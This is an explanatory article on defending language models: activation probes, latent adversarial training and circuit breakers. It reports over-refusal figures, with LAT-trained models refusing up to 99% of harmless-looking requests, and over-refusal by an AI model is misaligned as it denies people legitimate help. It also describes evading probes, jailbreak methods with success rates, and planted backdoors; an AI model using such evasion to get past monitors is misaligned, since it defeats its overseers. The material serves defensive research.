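# Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers as support for activation monitoring

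## Activation monitors and why the model itself might be trained

An activation monitor scores a language model's internal states, rather than its text, for some unwanted property, such as help with a cyberattack. The most common kind is a probe, a small, often linear classifier that a developer trains on those states. Probes take almost no compute to run, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report using such monitors to guard commercial models. But an attacker who searches long enough may find an input that yields a harmful answer while the internal states look harmless. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix this by training the language model as well as the monitor. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the model learns to behave well while an adversary perturbs its internal states. Circuit breakers move the states that accompany harmful content away from their original directions,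 so that the model can no longer use them to answer. Such training may make the model safer without making a monitor more reliable, because the monitor's reliability depends on what its probe measures.

### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This first vector is the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most large models. Each layer computes an update from the token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what was there:

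h(after layer ℓ+1) = h(after layer ℓ) + update from layer ℓ+1

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In later layers, this vector also carries information from the surrounding text, so the activation at "kill" differs between a question about stopping a computer process and a threat, even though the token's embedding is the same in both.

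A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, with vectors of three numbers instead of thousands, let h = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w · h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and the score is about 0.67. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. The developer collects activations on harmful and harmless examples and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels, without changing the language model.

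A monitor must combine the scores of a conversation's many tokens, and the method it uses can affect how many attacks it misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks buried in very long ones. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless text diluted the signal. The design the paper selected, a more elaborate probe that takes the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3%.

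Probes that score an answer while the model is still writing it are harder to train, because the training label covers the entire exchange but the opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless. An ordinary loss function penalises the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, smoothed the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Each change helped on its own, and using both helped most. Their best probe used the activations of every layer. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers (people hired to attack the system), its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, was about 1.4%.

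### Counting catches and false alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Monitors are usually compared by their recall, the share of harmful requests they flag, at a fixed limit on false alarms. Suppose 10,000 benign requests and 200 harmful ones arrive. If the threshold lets at most 1% of the benign requests trigger an alarm, there can be up to 100 false alarms. If 180 of the harmful requests score above that threshold, the monitor's recall is 90%, and it misses the other 20.

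A false-alarm rate of 1% is a lenient limit. In this example, 100 of the 280 alarms are false, and if there were 2 harmful requests instead of 200, about 98% of the alarms would be false. A system that refused on every alarm would then refuse mostly harmless requests, which is over-refusal. Developers therefore set stricter limits. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

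Many papers report AUROC instead, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, but two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently once a threshold is set. For example, one monitor might score 90% of harmful cases above every benign case and the remaining 10% below all of them, while another scores every harmful case above 90% of the benign cases but below the top 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at 1% false positives the first catches 90% of the harmful cases and the second catches none. A near-perfect AUROC can also mislead if the probe relies on an accidental feature of the test data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors for AI agents, draws on earlier work to warn that a value of .998 need not mean that the detector identifies malicious content.

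### Monitors in service

Probes are attractive mostly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds only the probe's arithmetic. Earlier work at Anthropic found that linear probes performed comparably to a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and the Gemini results are more favourable. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for offensive cyber help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as the classifier and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Google used these findings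 when it put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's system works similarly. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second model that reads the text. The final score for those exchanges combines the probe's score with the second model's. Over a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version of these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues call this month a shadow deployment, which ordinarily means scoring live traffic without acting on the result, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* simply calls it deployment. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that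 drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. These results are for the probe and the text classifier together, so they don't show how well the probe would work alone.

The use of activation monitors has spread during 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse in real time, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding activation classifiers against cyber abuse to the safeguards of GPT-5.6. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, recommends activation monitors as one layer among several. Its July report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,500 fixed jailbreak templates (ways of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards). It found none that worked across a whole domain of harm on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many that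 did on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The test cannot separate the effect of probes from that of other safeguards, so it does not show that probes made the first two models more resistant. Google had also reported using probes in production, though only for cyber misuse.

### What evasion costs, and what retraining the probe leaves alone

An attacker can optimise inputs so that a model produces harmful output while a probe scores its activations as harmless. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) used this method to cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, though some kinds of probe held up better than others. This result supersedes the claim in the 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* that probes are more robust than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. It is also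 in tension with Anthropic's remark that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs, although that may well be true of people typing prompts into a hosted product, which is what Anthropic tested. Kramár and colleagues say that their own probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence.

When Bailey and colleagues had a model write SQL, the language for querying databases, evading the monitors lowered its performance on the task, an effect they call an obfuscation tax. A monitor can therefore be worth having even where an attacker can evade it, because someone who wants a working exploit gains little from a model that has become worse at writing code. The result also suggests that if training could tie useful harmful computation more tightly to activations that a probe recognises, evasion would lower performance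 further.

It is less clear how much a defender can rely on this loss. Cunningham and colleagues measured a comparable loss from jailbreaks built to get past the older, text-based classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack but only to 49% under another. An attacker would look for jailbreaks that reduce performance less. Timm and colleagues also cite 2026 research in which the loss from jailbreaking disappears as models grow more capable, and conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety. That research concerns jailbreaks in general, not the evasion of activation monitors, so the SQL finding may still hold. But the finding covers only one task, and a defender would want to see it repeated on a current model before relying on it.

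Retraining only the probe, with the inputs that evaded it added to its training data, does not remove the cause of the evasion. Retraining moves the probe's boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" activations, but the model can still produce the same harmful text from the same range of internal states. An attacker who can optimise against the old probe can start over against the new one. Bailey and colleagues say their own suggestions alleviate the weakness but do not completely fix it.

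### Two aims for training the model

The remaining option is to train the model itself, with one of two aims. The first is to keep harmful computation detectable, so that whatever an attacker does, a monitor can still use the model's activations to detect a harmful answer. Obfuscated Adversarial Training (OAT) pursues this by training the model so that a frozen probe, one whose weights stay fixed, still scores its activations correctly on inputs optimised to mislead the probe. The second aim is to disable the harmful computation, so that there is no harmful answer to detect. Circuit breakers pursue this second aim, and LAT mostly does too.

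It would be convenient if one brought the other along, but they concern different quantities. What reaches the attacker is

P(harmful and unflagged) = P(harmful answer) × (1 − recall on harmful answers)

Disabling targets the first factor, the share of attacks that succeed, and detectability training targets the second, the share of successful attacks that the monitor misses. Either method can improve its own factor while worsening the other. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 attacks on model A obtain a harmful answer and the probe flags 396 of them, so 4 get through. Model B has had its harmful abilities largely disabled, and only 20 of the same 1,000 attacks succeed. But those 20 rely on unusual internal computations, so the probe flags only 5 and 15 get through. Model B is therefore much safer than model A without a monitor, but less safe with one.

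Model B is a concern because training that disables harmful computation changes the model's activations, and an existing probe learned its direction w from the old model's activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists monitors going stale after model updates as a separate problem. A developer can refit the probe on the new activations, but this helps only if they still separate harmful from harmless content. Circuit breakers in particular are meant to move the activations on harmful content, and their objective doesn't require that a probe be able to detect the new ones. Conversely, a model whose harmful computation is fully visible to a monitor may still comply with every harmful request, in which case preventing harm depends on the monitor being switched on and on someone acting when it fires.

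### What the attacker can touch

That last condition holds in some deployments and not in others, and it depends on the attacker's access.

| Attacker can change | Typical setting | Does the developer's monitor still run? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A hosted chatbot or programming interface | Yes |
| Embeddings | A model running on the attacker's own machine; research tests | Only if the attacker leaves it on |
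| Activations | The same | Only if the attacker leaves it on |
| Weights | Open-weight or stolen models | Only if the attacker leaves it on |

Every model in the comparison by Timm and colleagues belongs in the first row, as do the Gemini and Claude deployments. The company runs the model, the customer supplies text, and the customer cannot remove a monitor. Someone who has downloaded the weights can set embeddings or activations directly, can train the model further, and has no reason to run a monitor. Keeping harmful computation detectable therefore does not protect against such a person, though disabling it might if the disabling survives further training. Paid fine-tuning services fall between these cases, since the customer's data changes the weights but the company still runs the model and can read its activations.

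Most research on training models for robustness nonetheless tests them with representation-level attacks, which optimise embeddings or activations as continuous vectors instead of choosing words. Customers of a hosted chatbot cannot carry out these attacks. Researchers use them because every text prompt corresponds to a particular sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can set embeddings freely has every option a text attacker has and many more. A defence that withstands a serious search of this kind has therefore passed a harder test than any text attack could provide. If a defence fails, it may still be useful behind an interface that accepts only text, and how much the failure matters depends on which row of the table the model will end up in.

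## Latent adversarial training, from untargeted to targeted

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a neural network robust, automatically searches for inputs on which the network fails and trains the network to handle them correctly. This fixes only the kinds of failure that the search finds. LAT searches for changes to the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Computer-vision researchers had tried this by 2018, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) extended it to language models of up to seven billion parameters.

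### The min-max objective

To write the objective down, cut the model in two at some layer. The lower part f turns an input x into activations, and the upper part g turns those activations into an output. A loss L measures how far the output is from the desired output y. Ordinary adversarial training solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and LAT changes only the place where the perturbation δ enters:

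minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, ‖δ‖ is the norm (length) of the perturbation, and ε is the largest norm allowed. The adversary tries to solve the inner maximization, and training tries to solve the outer minimization. Neither can be solved exactly in a large network, so the procedure alternates between them. With the weights fixed, the adversary uses projected gradient descent, taking several gradient steps that raise the loss and shrinking δ back to norm ε whenever it grows longer. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss with δ fixed.

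Activations are easier to search than text because they are continuous, so gradients show how to adjust them in small steps. Casper and colleagues put more weight on the fact that activations represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form. The space of possible inputs is so large that any search will miss rare failures, but the internal state behind a failure may be only a small perturbation away, even when the text that triggers it is almost impossible to find. Many of the states the adversary reaches correspond to no real input. This is deliberate, because a model that behaves well across all of them should also behave well in the few that an unforeseen input would produce. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to stand in for the effects of such inputs, and say they are not defending against someone who can edit activations.

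### A linear example

Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request whenever a single linear readout of the activation h is positive:

margin = u · h + b

Let the margin be 1.2 and the norm of u be 0.5. A perturbation δ changes the margin by u · δ, and the most damaging δ of norm ε points directly against u, so

worst margin = 1.2 − 0.5ε

At ε = 2 the worst margin is 0.2, so the model still refuses. At ε = 6 it is −1.8, so the model complies. The margin reaches zero at a norm of 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4.

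The direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size. In 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation of norm 6 typically changes this margin by only about 6 × 0.5 / √4096, or 0.05. Casper and colleagues therefore used random perturbations of the same norm as a control. If noise had worked as well as LAT, there would have been no need to compute adversarial perturbations.

To withstand every perturbation of norm 6, training must raise the ratio of the margin to the norm of u from 2.4 to more than 6. It can raise the margin above 3, reduce the norm of u below 0.2, or combine smaller changes to both. For example, a margin of 2 and a norm of 0.3 leave a margin of 2 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.2 after the worst perturbation. Doubling both the margin and the norm of u does not help, since the ratio stays at 2.4.

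Training can also reach a less welcome solution. If the lower layers make every activation ten times longer and the upper layers weight it a tenth as strongly, the margin on unperturbed inputs stays at 1.2 while the norm of u falls to 0.05. The worst perturbation of norm 6 then lowers the margin by only 0.3, yet the model treats harmful requests exactly as before. A fixed norm bound does not rule this out. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that accounts for how widely each neuron's activations vary and found no clear difference from the plain norm, which is somewhat reassuring.

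Real networks are nonlinear, so the most damaging direction changes from one point to the next, and the adversary needs repeated steps to follow it.

### Results on held-out attacks and trojans

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. In each task they planted trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong response. They then continued training on clean, trigger-free data using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations. They ran each method at several norm bounds and compared the best trade-offs between performance on clean data and robustness.

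On images, LAT clearly outperformed ordinary adversarial training. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard vision network, and the test used 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT increased the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for these attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than they had been at the start.

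The language results are much weaker. A text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured gained 1.1% more from LAT on human-written attacks and 1.0% more on trojans. For generation, the team used two datasets. With each, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples with the same eight trojans mixed in, and then on desirable examples alone. LAT removed the trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other. Under some settings, all three methods entrenched a trojan further.

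Two features of the design make the small language gains hard to interpret. First, the adversarial-training baseline for text perturbed embeddings, so the experiment compared changing a token's first vector with changing its vector three or four layers later. Second, the team chose LAT's layer by trying several and looking for good clean and robust performance. The baseline had no such setting to tune, and that difference could easily produce a 1% advantage. The team did not test jailbreaks, but suggested that training with an adversary that has a specific harmful target might work against them.

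### Giving the adversary a target

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) built an adversary for targeted LAT, which pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer. An untargeted adversary raises the loss on the desired answer. When the desired answer is a refusal, the untargeted adversary succeeds as soon as the refusal becomes unlikely, even if the model produces gibberish instead. Some of the training then teaches the model to resist being pushed toward gibberish, which is of no use to an attacker.

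The training data are triples of a harmful request, a harmless answer c (here a refusal) and a harmful answer r. With h for the activations on the request, the adversary looks for the δ within the norm bound that minimises

L_attack = −log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ))

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The model then trains with that perturbation in place, on the same two terms with the answers exchanged and a third term added:

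L_model = −log P(c | h + δ) − log(1 − P(r | h + δ)) + L_benign

Suppose that without a perturbation the refusal has probability 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. The two defensive terms are then 0.11 and 0.05, so the model has little left to learn from this example. If the adversary finds a δ that changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the terms rise to 1.20 and 0.92, and the same example now provides a strong training signal.

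The term that pushes the model away from the harmful answer is −log(1 − P(r)). It approaches zero as P(r) does, so making an already improbable answer even less probable barely lowers the loss. A simpler term such as log P(r) would fall without limit, and training could keep lowering it even as the model got worse at everything else.

L_benign is needed because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the defensive terms. Sheshadri and colleagues computed it on ordinary conversations without perturbations, using two versions. For Llama-2, they trained the model to reproduce the answers in the dataset. For Llama-3, they instead penalised the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. They found that the second version generally preserved performance better. One plausible reason is that the answers in a public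 dataset may be worse than those a capable model already gives.

The adversary can perturb only the tokens of the request, because the attack and the defence are evaluated on different answers to the same request. The activations on the answer therefore change only indirectly, through attention to the request tokens.

### Layers, norm bound and inner steps

Casper and colleagues perturbed a single early layer, the third of 24 in one model and the fourth of 32 in another. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own norm bound. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. They chose the bound by trying several values for each experiment, and reported that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly affected the outcome. In one unlearning experiment,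 an adversary at an earlier layer needed a smaller bound, because with a larger one the adversary overpowered the training and the model failed to unlearn.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of these settings in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They perturbed the embeddings and the same four layers with a norm bound of 6, and alternated 16 adversary steps with 4 model updates. When they restricted the adversary to one layer at a time on Qwen3-8B, attack success fell most for layers 8 to 16 and much less for the embeddings and final layers. Attack success kept falling as the bound grew, but only slowly beyond a norm of 1. They took this to mean that 6 is a safe choice and reused it on two other models. However, the curve covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how much a larger bound reduces capability.

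The adversary needs enough steps to reach the bound. In the linear example, suppose each step has length 0.5. Eight steps can travel a distance of 4, which is ample for a bound of 2. With a bound of 6, the same eight steps stop at norm 4 and leave a margin of −0.8, while the true worst case is −1.8. The developer would report training at norm 6 but would have trained only at norm 4. Sixteen steps can travel 8, which is enough to reach the bound.

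Extra steps add a lot of computation, since each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an adversary with eight steps accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation.

### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues began their jailbreak experiments with refusal training, which uses the two defensive terms without perturbation. They then added embedding perturbations, a method from earlier work, and finally added targeted LAT to both. The table gives their results for the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates the quality of answers in conversation. The last five rows show results for jailbreaks. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request, a prefilling attack supplies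 the start of the answer, AutoPrompt and GCG search for effective strings of tokens, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with many example exchanges.

| Llama-3-8B-instruct | Original | Refusal training | With embedding perturbations and targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
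| Attack success: direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The full method did at least as well as refusal training against every attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Training with an untargeted adversary reduced general performance somewhat less. Its protection was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against prefilling and GCG.

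It is less clear how much of this comes from LAT itself, because the last column combines it with the embedding perturbations. The experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat give a partial answer. Refusal training with embedding perturbations alone cut the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%, of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, so also perturbing the deeper layers could lower these rates by only a few more points.

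The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader based on GPT-4o, and after checking by hand they estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" it recorded were not real. A second grader counted even more attacks as successful, putting the many-shot attack's success rate on the original Llama-2 at 94.9%, compared with 20.8% from the first. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than any single number. Some hand-written prompts still got past the trained Llama-3 model, though the team found such prompts relatively hard to find.

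The training perturbs activations, but these tests used only text-based attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues left embedding and activation attacks, and any comparison with circuit breakers, to future work.

### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor is a good test of the reasoning behind LAT, because the defender does not know the trigger. Any trigger must work by shifting the model's activations. If the shift has a norm below ε, the adversary's search space includes it, and training can in principle neutralise it without anyone discovering the trigger text.

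Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They retrained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another by comparison with a frozen copy of itself. Its loss is

−log σ(β log[P(c) / P₀(c)] − β log[P(r) / P₀(r)])

where P₀ is the frozen copy's probability and β sets how sharply the loss responds. In the LAT version, the adversary minimises this loss with c and r exchanged, and the model then minimises it in the original order. A separate reward model scored the harmlessness of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

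On one of the five models, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone and to 2.7 with LAT added. On another, it rose from −6.95 to −1.3 with DPO alone and to 2.8 with LAT. In the least successful case, it rose from −4.6 to −4.3 with DPO alone and to 0.0 with LAT. That model scored 3.9 without the keyword, so the backdoor was weaker but still present. Sheshadri and colleagues say that LAT was very successful on all five models, which slightly overstates this last result. Relative to DPO, LAT lowered MMLU by one point or less in nine of the ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the tenth.

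Their third set of experiments concerned unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. They tested Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5% in biology. Training it directly against the hazardous texts lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%. LAT also helped RMU, an unlearning method closely related to circuit breakers that moves the activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. In a smaller experiment, Llama-2 was trained to forget the Harry Potter books. LAT cut a measure of remaining familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the story, and MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

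After at most 20 further training steps on two examples, models unlearned without LAT recovered on average 74.7% of the lost performance, and those unlearned with LAT recovered 59.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues say their study as a whole supports, but does not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. The relearning result counts against a strong form of this hypothesis, because knowledge that returns so quickly was probably still in the weights, though somewhat harder to reach. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model.

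### What LAT costs

LAT takes little computation by the standards of adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial strings of tokens during training. Measured in forward and backward passes, LAT used 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. On Llama-2, LAT equalled or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. Every experiment except R2D2 ran on a single GPU in under 12 hours, although all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

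He and colleagues reduced the cost further for language models that serve as classifiers. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions. Rh gives the coordinates of h along them, and the correction replaces these with learned values Wh + b while leaving the rest of h unchanged. Correcting only the last token was not enough, because later layers also use the other perturbed tokens, so the correction was applied to a run of tokens at the end of the input. The adversary ran on a lighter copy of the model that lacked a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, and the resulting perturbation was then applied to the full model.

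Together these changes cut computation per step by 29.6% on average and trained parameters equal in number to only 0.0118% of the model's, but they left models considerably less robust than full LAT did. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% under full LAT. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the rates were 26% and 10%. On a smaller model, GCG succeeded 89% of the time when the lighter copy lacked half the neurons, which suggests a limit to how far computation can be cut this way. He and colleagues tested film reviews, spam and a password game, and whether the method would preserve refusals in a chatbot remains unknown.

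LAT may reduce a model's capabilities more than the early figures suggest. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) report the same MMLU score for Llama-3 after LAT as Sheshadri and colleagues did, 61.3%. But they also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its score fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Damage to the model's writing could easily leave its MMLU score unchanged, because the model only has to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test, while solving a mathematics problem takes a chain of correct steps.

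The two papers report conflicting results for Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues report that after LAT the model still answered 96.2% of harmless requests and scored 0.586 on a single-turn version of MT-Bench. Le and colleagues report 0.13 on harmless requests and 0.238 on the first turn of MT-Bench. The teams may have used different harmless requests, but that would hardly explain the gap on MT-Bench, so they probably did not test the same model in the same way. A developer would have to measure again how much LAT reduces the model's performance.

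### Training on personality statements

Targeted LAT needs a large collection of harmful requests and answers. In the comparison by Merzouk and colleagues, the LAT baseline used 4,947 harmful requests and 165,297 harmless ones. Their method, latent personality alignment, uses 66 statements from a public collection of personality-test items and no harmful content. Each statement describes an undesirable trait, such as "I insult people", and the desired answer is "I do not agree with this statement". The adversary perturbs activations to make the model agree, and the model learns to disagree anyway. The team trained only a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the model's weight matrices, and each run finished within minutes on one GPU.

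After 30 training steps, the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods against Qwen3-8B were at or near zero, and scores on standard capability tests changed little. Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safeguards, improved less. Eight steps cut the success rate of direct requests from 79% to 33% and of GCG from 78% to 3%. The earlier version by Le and colleagues, with 45 desirable and 21 undesirable traits, came close to LAT on Llama-3 and kept GSM8K accuracy at 73.7%. It did little on Llama-2, where GCG still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model and 0% under LAT.

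It is surprising that personality training works, and the reason is uncertain. A model trained to disagree may simply become more reluctant to do anything. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the model with personality training 66%, and the model with LAT 99%. Personality training therefore increased over-refusal, though much less than LAT did. Le and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two methods on the same test with Llama models, which refused 97.3% of requests after personality training and 99.6% after LAT. Because the two versions of personality training use different statements and different models, the more favourable figure should not be assumed to be typical.

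The control experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier version, reversing the desired answers made the model less robust than the original against most attacks. In the later version, reversed answers, shuffled answers and irrelevant traits could all eventually reduce the success rate of direct harmful requests to a low level, but they severely damaged capability. If agreeing with "I insult people" also leads to refusals, then some of the protection must come from the adversarial training itself or from general damage, and the content of the statements mainly affects how much capability survives. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with bad traits suppresses a narrow direction in the activations, but they call this an interpretation and propose testing it with a probe that compares that direction with the refusal direction.

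LAT also has uses outside refusal. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, adapted it to stop a model from repeating confidential parts of its input. An adversary perturbs the model's activations to draw out the confidential text, and the model is trained to withhold it, with a KL term to preserve ordinary behaviour. A model trained against verbatim leaks may still paraphrase a secret, so a second language model also checks every output. LAT reduces how often this monitor has to intervene.

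### Outside the bound, and beside the probe

Even when LAT works as intended, its guarantee is narrow, because the objective doesn't penalise failures under perturbations larger than those used in training. In the linear example, training at norm 6 could end with a margin of 2 and a readout of norm 0.3, which raises the tipping point from 2.4 to 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. A perturbation of norm 8 can still reduce the margin to 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, at which point the model complies.

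An attacker who can set activations directly can exceed the bound. Someone who can only type text cannot choose a perturbation, but a reworded request may still shift the activations by more than ε, since ε is a training setting unrelated to how far rewording can move them. Even inside the bound, the protection is only empirical. The adversary finds damaging perturbations for the requests in the training set, without proof that they are the worst ones.

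For monitoring, the more important gap is that the loss has no term for a probe. The loss depends on the probabilities of answers, and therefore on whatever information the model's upper layers use from the activations. A probe measures activations along its own direction w. If w is at right angles to u in the linear example, training can shift harmful and harmless activations along w, even until they overlap, without changing the loss. The monitor would then be useless even though the model had become more robust.

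Suppose instead that training leaves the probe intact, and that an attacker has to move an activation by a distance of 1 along w to get below the alarm threshold. Obtaining a harmful answer that the probe misses requires both movements. The shortest perturbation that does this has norm √(2.4² + 1²) = 2.6 before training and √(6.7² + 1²), or about 6.8, after it. The attack has become much harder, but entirely because eliciting the harmful answer now takes a larger perturbation. The probe adds 0.2 to the distance before training and less than 0.1 after it.

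This result depends a good deal on the angle between the two directions. If the probe and the refusal depend on the same signal that a request is harmful, so that w lines up with u, one push defeats both. If w points the opposite way, the push that breaks the refusal raises the probe's score, so the attacker cannot use it to evade the probe as well. LAT does not determine which case holds, and only measurements on trained models can show which one a developer has. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines one such direction, which accompanies refusal.

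## Circuit breakers that reroute harmful representations

Unlike LAT, circuit breakers don't need an adversary to search for damaging perturbations throughout training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method they called representation rerouting. They trained models on ordinary harmful text until the activations on that text pointed in new directions, which left the later layers unable to continue a harmful answer. The term "circuit breaker" compares this effect to an electrical breaker cutting off a current.

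Zou and colleagues base the case for circuit breakers on the premise that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, disabling that representation defends against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and the developer needs examples only of harmful answers. But a model may be able to reach the same harmful answer through activations unlike any in the training data, in which case the method protects only against attacks that produce activations similar to those in the data.

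### The circuit breaker set and the retain set

One of the two training datasets, the circuit breaker set, contains text whose activations should change. Zou and colleagues built it by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories. They tested the finished models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, so they removed any training example whose wording overlapped heavily with a HarmBench request.

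The retain set contains text whose activations should not change. It combines UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a dataset for detecting exaggerated refusals.

The training needs two adjustments when a model already refuses harmful requests. First, a harmful request in the training text may trigger the model's refusal mechanism, and the activations would then differ from those that produce a harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team therefore added examples that kept the harmful answer but dropped the request, which cut the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Second, they added refusals to the retain set so that rerouting would not damage the model's existing refusals. Without these added refusals, the average success rate was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model became worse at ordinary conversation, so the team kept them.

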